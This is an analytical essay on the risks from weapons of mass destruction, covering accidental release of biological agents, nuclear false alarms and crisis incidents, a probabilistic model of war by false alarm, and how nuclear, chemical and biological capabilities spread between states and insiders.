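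Defenders of careful ownership can point out that old weapons never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, though they were often badly handled, and that modern ones are much safer. Critics can answer that experts called the old ones safe too, and were wrong about some. William Stevens, a former safety official at Sandia, wrote in 2001 that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion with a modern American warhead is probably very small, but outsiders don't know enough about Russian, Chinese, Pakistani or North Korean weapons to say the same about those.

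### Biological agents

A biological agent has no equivalent of a nuclear weapon's strong link, the switch that keeps power from the detonators until someone deliberately arms the weapon. The agent can infect people from the moment someone grows it, so safety depends on walls, filters, vaccines and the people who handle it.

The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the network who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people. They worked on plague, smallpox, Marburg virus and other diseases. In 1988 a Biopreparat scientist, Nikolai Ustinov, accidentally pricked himself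 with a needle carrying Marburg virus and died. Alibek reports that colleagues recovered the virus from his body and developed it as a weapon because it was more potent than the original.

The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a military laboratory. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that it had spread through the air, not through meat as Soviet officials had claimed. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the researchers relied on interviews with families, gravestones, an official list of the dead, and notes that local pathologists had hidden. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

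The researchers mapped where the patients had been in the daytime and found that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

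Alibek blames the accident on a missing air filter. He says a worker removed a clogged filter for cleaning, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He heard this second-hand, and the date he gives, the last Friday in March, does not fit the wind direction that day. If he is right about the filter, forgetting one part was enough to cause the accident. The Soviet government continued the programme afterwards, building a larger anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and putting Biopreparat in charge of it.

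Unlike anthrax, a contagious agent could spread well beyond the people first exposed. In a simple model, each infected person infects R others on average, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1. If R is 3, a single infected laboratory worker has about a two-in-three chance of starting an outbreak that keeps growing until people build up immunity or act to stop it. If a few people cause most of the infections, as happened with SARS in 2003, the chance falls to about a quarter, which is still far higher than one in a million.

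A contagious weapon may have escaped in 1971, when ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. In 2002 the American physician Alan Zelicoff argued that the first patient was on a research ship when she breathed in virus from an open-air weapons test. Soviet health officials thought she had caught it on shore. They isolated the patients and vaccinated about 50,000 people, and the outbreak ended.

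### The influenza of 1977

The virus that caused the 1977 influenza pandemic probably came from a freezer. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from people in 1957. It reappeared in northern China in May 1977, then spread through the Soviet Union and most of the world within about a year. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950.

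In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall agreed that the outbreak was probably not natural and considered three explanations. One was that the virus had escaped from a laboratory that kept old strains. But it appeared in several parts of China at about the same time, which is hard to explain by one leak, and Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied having worked with it.

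The 1977 virus could also have come from a failed vaccine trial. In 1976 a related virus had broken out at an American army base, so several countries wanted a vaccine. Some samples of the 1977 virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, possibly because someone had tried to weaken it for a live vaccine. A leading Chinese virologist reportedly told an American colleague that the virus had come from trials on several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall thought the third possibility, deliberate release as a weapon, was unlikely. They did not think the evidence could settle the question, but they considered a failed vaccine trial very plausible.

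Most people who fell ill were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957. Their immunity helped keep the pandemic mild, but people would have no such immunity to an agent that nobody had been exposed to before.

The 1977 outbreak is evidence that an organism kept for peaceful purposes can spread worldwide by mistake. None of the likely explanations involves a weapon, so the outbreak can't be used to estimate how often weapons laboratories leak. A ban on biological weapons would not remove this danger, because vaccine makers and medical researchers would still keep dangerous organisms. A weapons programme adds to the danger by growing agents in large quantities, selecting them for their power to kill, and hiding accidents from the doctors who treat the victims.

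### Which accidents could become global

An accident with chemical weapons would almost certainly remain local or regional. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in a valley in Utah after the US Army tested nerve agent at a nearby proving ground. A larger release near a city could kill thousands of people, but the agent would weaken as it spread.

An accidental nuclear explosion could be far worse. Wellerstein estimates that if the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, fallout would have reached deadly levels over nearly 1,000 square miles. Scientists at Los Alamos considered whether one exploding weapon might set off others beside it, and in 1975 they warned that "there may be a problem". But even several explosions at one base would burn only one area, so the accident would have to start a war to become a global catastrophe.

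In 1959, Sandia warned that a government might mistake such an accident for the start of a nuclear attack. Wellerstein doubts that anyone would have made this mistake over Goldsboro, because an attack would be unlikely to begin with a single bomb in North Carolina and no enemy bomber in sight. An explosion at a missile base during a crisis would be harder to recognize as an accident. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan did not fire back, but the missile carried no warhead and the two countries were not in a crisis.

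Suppose an accidental nuclear explosion had a one-in-20 chance of starting a nuclear war. If accidental explosions were as rare as the American limits imply, they would add only about a one-in-14-million chance of nuclear war each year. If such explosions were a thousand times more likely, they would add about a one-in-14,000 chance.

A contagious biological agent is the only weapon of mass destruction whose accidental release could by itself cause a global catastrophe. Most releases would not cause one, because the agent would have to spread easily, kill a large share of the people it infected, and spread faster than quarantine and vaccines could contain it. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a medical laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the same building. She infected only her mother, who survived. But no state now admits to having biological weapons, so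 outsiders cannot know which agents a secret programme keeps or how well it contains them.

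## Whether false alarms and crises can start a war nobody wants

A government is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack if it already fears another country. Such fear can grow between two states that would both prefer peace.

A state that arms to protect itself also becomes more able to attack. Its neighbours can't be sure what the weapons are for, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less secure. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons can ease or worsen the dilemma depending on their design. The submarine missiles of the 1970s could hit cities but not hardened silos, so they were suited to retaliation but nearly useless for disarming an enemy. An accurate missile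 with several warheads, by contrast, looks like preparation for a first strike even if its owner only wants to deter one.

Thomas Schelling described how a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" can affect both sides in the last hours before a war. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same about him.

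A simplified calculation shows when fear of an attack could lead a leader to strike first. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack. If the enemy strikes first, her country suffers damage A. If she strikes first, it suffers only the enemy's weakened retaliation, B. Striking first reduces the expected damage to her country when pA is greater than B, or p is greater than B/A. If a first strike would spare her country nine tenths of the damage, any suspicion above 10 per cent is enough. If the enemy could retaliate just as heavily after a first strike, she gains nothing by striking, even if she is certain of an attack. The enemy makes the same calculation, so anything that makes her more afraid of an attack also gives the enemy more reason to fear one from her.

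Wars rarely begin because one side expects an imminent attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked at 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three that began mainly for this reason: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Leaders evidently tolerate a good deal of fear without striking, but hardly any of them had to decide within minutes based on a machine's warning.

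### Four false alarms

American officers handle a possible missile attack in stages. A report by two US senators, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described three kinds of conference call. Duty officers at the command posts hold a missile display conference to discuss a suspicious signal. If the threat still seems possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, brings in the president. In 1979 duty officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and over 1,500 more about routine matters. There were four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. By October 1980 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

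One of the four happened on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the west coast misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom later said the call made him wonder what to do with his "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

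Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

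Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The test data stayed on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's officers could check the display against the satellites and radars, which showed no launches.

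This alarm never reached the stage of a missile attack conference, so top leaders had no decision to make about retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists mistakenly says that they "decided against retaliation".

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) places the call on 9 November 1979, as the National Security Archive did in 2012. Kimball (2019), in a nearly identical article, places it on 3 June 1980. The time and the figure of 2,200 fit June better, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. and came from a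 fault that replaced zeros with twos, which could produce 2,200 but not 1,400. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, and the fault could not have produced the 250. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account many years later, and one of them may have combined two nights.

The June 1980 fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, then 200, then 2,020. NORAD's own screen showed nothing, because its data travelled by a different route.

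In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines, but no bomber moved. Officers at the command posts soon suspected an error, because the sensors showed no launches and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. Under the standing rules, such a conference also prompted precautions, so calling it raised the alert, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

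NORAD installed a software fix, but the error returned on 6 June and the crews started their engines again. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious". He was still confident that the United States would not attack on false information, but he worried partly that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real attack.

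Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at the Soviet satellite control centre south of Moscow reported one American missile launch, then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars never confirmed the launches.

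According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviet Union from firing its missiles. The officer, Petrov, deserves credit for his judgement, but he had no authority to launch anything. Had he reported an attack, a launch would still have required senior officers to believe him without support from radar and political leaders to give the order. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, rank the false alarm as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further.

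Petrov's decision still mattered, because relations were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and in November some Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without realising it. In the RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett calls this a one-sided crisis, in which only one side thinks there is a crisis. Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. If they were frightened, the episode is a clear case of the security dilemma, since NATO officers thought they were only practising.

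On 25 January 1995, a research rocket built to study the northern lights took off from the Norwegian island of Andøya. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. On their screens, the rocket resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian officers apparently feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude could disable their electronics before a larger strike. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him with his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes, the radar showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

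This alarm went further than the other three. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which warning of an attack led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. But accounts that say Yeltsin was about to launch go beyond the public evidence, because nobody has shown that his advisers recommended a launch.

### Mistakes in the middle of a crisis

Relations were fairly calm in 1995, and officers had good reason to doubt that an attack was likely. In a crisis they have less reason to doubt it, and their rules may change too. According to research by Bruce Blair that Barrett and colleagues cite, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and signs of attack from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. During a crisis, intelligence might already count as one of the two, so one faulty sensor could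 be enough to produce that warning. NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the main test of what happens under such pressure. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and was blockading the island. On 27 October American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, but their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The US government had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but the Soviet captains later said that nobody had told them. The crew of B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow, the air on board was foul and very hot, and the explosions sounded like an attack.

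Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. By Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after it surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired warning shots. The popular version, in which three officers had to vote and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond what the witnesses described. Other Soviet submarine officers doubted that Savitsky would ever have fired. It is clear, however, that he had a nuclear weapon, that American ships were harassing him, and that neither government could control what he did next.

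On the same day, Charles Maultsby, an American U-2 spy plane pilot, got lost near the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. He flew over Soviet territory in the far east, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba also shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot.

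A false missile alarm followed the next morning. Sagan found that radar operators in New Jersey had reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD officers became sure the alarm was false when the predicted time of impact passed with no explosion in Tampa.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can unintentionally escalate a crisis. In accidental escalation, a state does something it didn't intend to do, as when Maultsby strayed over Soviet territory. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the enemy will see the act as crossing a line. Savitsky could have seen the destroyers' practice charges this way. Better navigation would have kept Maultsby on course, but no improvement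 to American equipment would have revealed the torpedo to the destroyers' captains.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a supersonic BrahMos missile into Pakistan. It flew for about seven minutes and landed 124 kilometres inside the country, where it damaged property but killed nobody. India admitted the mistake two days later. It first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, then dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistani radar crews tracked the missile but could not tell whether it carried a warhead. Pakistan's government protested and asked for a joint investigation.

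A similar accident could have been far more dangerous in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases on purpose, because an accidental launch would have looked like part of the attack. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead.

### A model of war by false alarm

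Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely a false alarm is to start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They treated false alarms as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If a given type of alarm occurs x times a year on average, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e⁻ˣᵗ.

They then use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst adds their rates. If several things all have to go wrong, the analyst multiplies the rate of the first by the probabilities of the rest. In calm times, for example, a false alarm leads to war only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers pass it up to the president, and the president decides to launch. The yearly rate of war by this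 path is the yearly rate of alarms that serious, multiplied by the probabilities of the last two steps.

A crisis adds another way for a false alarm to start a war. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis even a minor alarm can reach the president if nobody explains it in time. They assume that explaining an alarm takes about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance it is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). If American screens show missiles from Russian silos, there may be 20 minutes to decide, and only about one false alarm in 300 would still be unexplained by then. If they show missiles from a nearby submarine, there may be three minutes, and about two in five would still be unexplained. For a Russian leader facing submarine missiles, the best guess is that there would be no time to decide.

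American crews had 999 minor alarms between 1977 and 1983, with yearly totals from 43 to 255. At that average rate, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They put the probability of such a crisis between zero and 6 per cent a year, with 2 per cent most likely. These assumptions imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year, but those hours account for roughly half of the total risk in their main estimate.

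They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. The preprint of their paper gives these annual probabilities that a false alarm leads either country to launch. The middle column allows for a launch in calm times or in a crisis, and the last column assumes that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis.

| Annual probability of a launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
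|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both keep submarines far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The top of the 90 per cent range is 350 times the bottom in the middle column and 5,000 times the bottom in the last. The main causes of this spread include uncertainty about how much time leaders would have, how many serious alarms occur, whether an alarm would seem to show land-based or submarine missiles, and what a leader would do.

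Nobody has good evidence about what a leader would do in a false alarm. In the *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013), Barrett and colleagues start by treating every launch probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. They found no relevant case during a crisis, so the average for a crisis remains 50 per cent. For calm times they found one case, Yeltsin's in 1995, and his decision not to launch lowers the average to one in three. That figure comes from the starting assumption and a single case, so it does not show that one president in three would start a nuclear war in calm times. Someone who thinks leaders are far more cautious could divide the calm-time part of the estimate by ten or a hundred, and nothing in the model would prove them wrong.

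The number of false alarms has little effect on the model's estimate for calm times. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a serious alarm reaches the president from the number of such alarms so far, so twice as many harmless alarms would roughly halve the chance for each one. The estimate rests largely on 37 years without a disaster and the one-in-three figure for a leader's decision. Multiplying 1/37 by 1/3 gives about 0.9 per cent a year, which is close to the half of their mean that comes from calm times.

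Barrett and colleagues also checked their results against history. No false alarm started a war between 1975 and 2012, which would be unlikely if the true risk had been above 8 per cent a year. This is a weak test, because a risk of 2 per cent a year would still have left a 47 per cent chance of no such war in those 37 years.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the estimate. The model treats Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones and uses alarm rates from around 1980. It also treats false alarms as independent of crises, but the alarm over Tampa suggests they are linked, since watching for missiles from Cuba created new ways to make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, including the rate of crises, but that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single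 number.

Their result for lower alert levels is more robust, but only because it follows almost directly from an assumption. If a country on lowered alert can't launch in response to a false alarm, and both countries lower their alert half the time, the risk falls by about half. The Russian arms control specialist Pavel Podvig had suggested lowering alert levels secretly, so that an enemy would never know when a surprise attack might succeed. But one side might learn to detect when the other's alert is lowered. Moving submarines away from the enemy's coast instead gives officers more time to explain an alarm.

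For this route to war, the model supports the people who blame posture. All of the risk in the model comes from launch on warning, so the risk would be zero for two countries with the same number of warheads and no ability or wish to launch early. But the model leaves out cases like B-59, in which a frightened commander might have fired a weapon without any false alarm from a satellite or radar.

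### Luck or safeguards

Some officials see the false alarms as proof that the safeguards work. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, but people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible step. Brzezinski (1978) had told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them. In a 2017 article, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the best-known close calls since 1945 and concluded that none had come very near to nuclear war.

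Sagan objects that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of these alarms, or if relations had been tenser, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or the wrong tape let officials avoid asking why one small fault could spread so far through the system. The auditing office of the US Congress did trace the false warnings partly to lax test procedures (GAO, 1985).

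The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that governments and many scholars assume someone must have been in control because no catastrophe happened. He calls it luck when the outcome depended on something outside the system of control, such as an officer who disobeyed or a second fault that cancelled the first. If such cases are common, the years without nuclear war are poor evidence that the weapons are under control.

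The safe outcomes can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect them. If each of the four false alarms had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, there would still have been a 66 per cent chance that all four ended safely. How each one ended is more informative. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers checked the display against independent sensors, as the designers had intended. Those cases support Hart and Goldwater. Petrov's case partly supports them too, because his job was to judge whether the signal was real. But he had trained as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues, who had trained as soldiers, might have reported an attack. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was close to pure luck, since it was one of four Soviet submarines that had sailed to the area, each with a nuclear torpedo.

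The safeguards thus look fairly good in calm times but much less reliable in a crisis. Several kinds of evidence could test this. Armed forces could stage realistic alarms without telling crews they were drills, and count how many crews reported an attack. If nearly all of them recognised the alarm as false, Petrov's character would matter less than people think. Investigators could check whether faults return after engineers fix them, as one fault did on 6 June 1980. Records of alarms during crises would be the most useful, because they would show whether officers still wait for confirmation when they expect war.

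Knowing how many alarms get through each check would also help. The 999 minor American alarms from 1977 to 1983 led to about six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences, so the first check stopped all but about one in 170. If the next check were equally good, a false alarm would reach an American president about once in 200 years. But six cases are far too few to show that the next check is that good, and a Russian alarm reached Yeltsin in 1995. NORAD stopped releasing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, and Russia and China have never published theirs.

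## Whether arsenals spread to others or provoke attack

A war started by a false alarm requires two armed states that fear each other, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of armed states. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs and twenty-five would make 300, although most of those pairs would have no quarrel. The Canberra commissioners thought the number of armed states would keep rising because as long as any state has the weapons, others will want them. They had mainly in mind rivals imitating each other. Weapons can also spread when a scientist sells his knowledge, a collapsing government loses track of its stockpiles, or an employee misuses the materials he works with.

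### Rivals who imitate each other

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sets out, and then criticises, the usual history of the bomb, in which each country built one because it feared another country. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany might. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that the balance had been destroyed and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. Britain and France feared the Soviet Union and doubted that an American president would risk American cities to save theirs. China had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s, and tested a bomb in 1964. India, which had fought China in 1962, tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan then set out to match India.

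Sagan calls this the security model and thinks it explains some cases well and others badly. He adds a domestic politics model, in which scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests, and a norms model, in which a government wants the bomb as a sign that its state is modern and important.

India fits the security model poorly. If China's test had convinced Indian leaders they needed a deterrent, they should have rushed to build one or looked for a nuclear-armed protector. They did neither consistently. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb would cost too much. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, claimed that India could have one in 18 months and fifty for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Shastri allowed some preparatory work, but Bhabha's successor stopped it. When Indira Gandhi approved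 India's 1974 test, her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion and her foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits this does not prove that she acted for domestic political reasons, because she never explained her decision.

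Security threats also don't fully explain France's decision to build a bomb. France began secret weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis, after which its leaders supposedly concluded that they couldn't rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European states faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build a bomb. Sagan thinks French leaders mainly wanted to restore their country's rank as a great power.

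*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of cases, defends the security model and argues that fear for national security shapes the domestic and symbolic motives too. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since Bhabha could hardly have lobbied so effectively without China's bomb as an argument.

The Canberra proposition holds for at least some states under any of these models. The commissioners' further claim that the need for the weapons would disappear along with them is much weaker. Disarmament by the great powers might well have removed France's motive as Sagan describes it, but not the motive of Israel, and possibly Pakistan, which he says may have built the bomb to counter a conventional threat.

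### Knowledge for sale

Spies and salesmen have made weapons easier to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a near copy.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spread the technology more widely. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied designs for its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope a bomb needs. In 1975 he took the designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan. From the late 1980s he and a network of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 the owner of a German ship bound for Libya diverted it to Italy at the request of Western governments, and officials there found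 centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme two months later and handed over drawings of a warhead, apparently a Chinese design from the 1960s that China had given to Pakistan. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and received a pardon. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

Khan's original theft does not fit the view that nuclear weapons spread from existing arsenals, because he stole from a civilian industry in a country with no nuclear weapons of its own. His network's warhead drawings strongly support that view, since they existed only because China had built the weapon. Investigators later found electronic copies of warhead designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and nobody can be sure who else has them. But drawings and parts were not enough to give Libya a bomb, and after years of buying from Khan it had run only small groups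 of centrifuges.

### When a government loses control of its stores

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries. Ukraine had more than 4,000, though Moscow kept the codes for the long-range missiles. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States paid to move and destroy weapons and to secure nuclear material. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan.

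No Soviet warhead is known to have reached a terrorist or a foreign government, but some nuclear material was stolen. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time. Nobody at the plant noticed, because small losses in processing were expected. The police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

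The outcome depended on American money and on governments that chose to cooperate. Sagan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also helped, because it let Ukraine accept the payments as aid in keeping an international commitment, without seeming to sell its weapons. Keeping them would have grouped Ukraine with North Korea and Iraq rather than France. Other scholars warned at the time that only nuclear weapons could protect Ukraine from Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. These attacks may well make other governments less willing to follow Ukraine's example, though they do not show that Ukraine could have used the missiles on its soil.

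Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of everything it had declared. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives to the inspectors. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. UN Geneva (2026) reported that in May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

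The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs were empty (Defence24, *Assad's chemical legacy*, 2026). The OPCW has raised 26 discrepancies in Syria's declaration since 2014. Nineteen remain open and may involve large quantities of chemical agent.

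Some of the stock may have gone missing. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the Syrian authorities had reported them to it, and that Syria's army was investigating. Danger in the region forced the inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026 and suspend their work there for several weeks. Syria's ambassador to the UN said Israeli attacks had at times halted the destruction work, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The Islamic State group used mustard gas during the civil war, though most evidence suggests it made its own.

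In Syria, a change of regime let inspectors in, although Blix had warned that no stockpile is safe because regimes change. It is more worrying that the previous government hid bombs, rockets and a production facility for more than a decade, despite years of inspection and suspicion. A world without nuclear weapons would depend on inspectors finding hidden weapons more reliably.

### The anthrax letters

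Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research, so suspicion soon fell on people who worked there.

The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's medical research institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI's scientific case rested on rare genetic variants found both in the anthrax from the letters and in anthrax from a flask he kept. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the science in 2011 and found the match consistent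 with the FBI's account, but said that science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The FBI replied that it had also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before the mailings.

If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government trusted to protect it, acting without authorisation. His institute was developing vaccines, so a ban on weapons would not have removed the flask. A biologist may need only a vial to carry out an attack, while a nuclear insider would usually need colleagues, codes and a heavy weapon. The American response may have made the problem worse, because spending on defence against biological attack rose steeply, and so did the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous agents.

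### Why there are nine owners and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could foresee a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. The number has since risen from four to nine. Six states have acquired the bomb since he spoke, including South Africa, which gave it up, and none has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006. This is far slower than Kennedy feared, and it is consistent with the gradual spread Waltz favored. Lack of ability does not explain the slow pace, since Sagan cites an estimate that about thirty countries could have built a bomb in the 1990s if they had tried.

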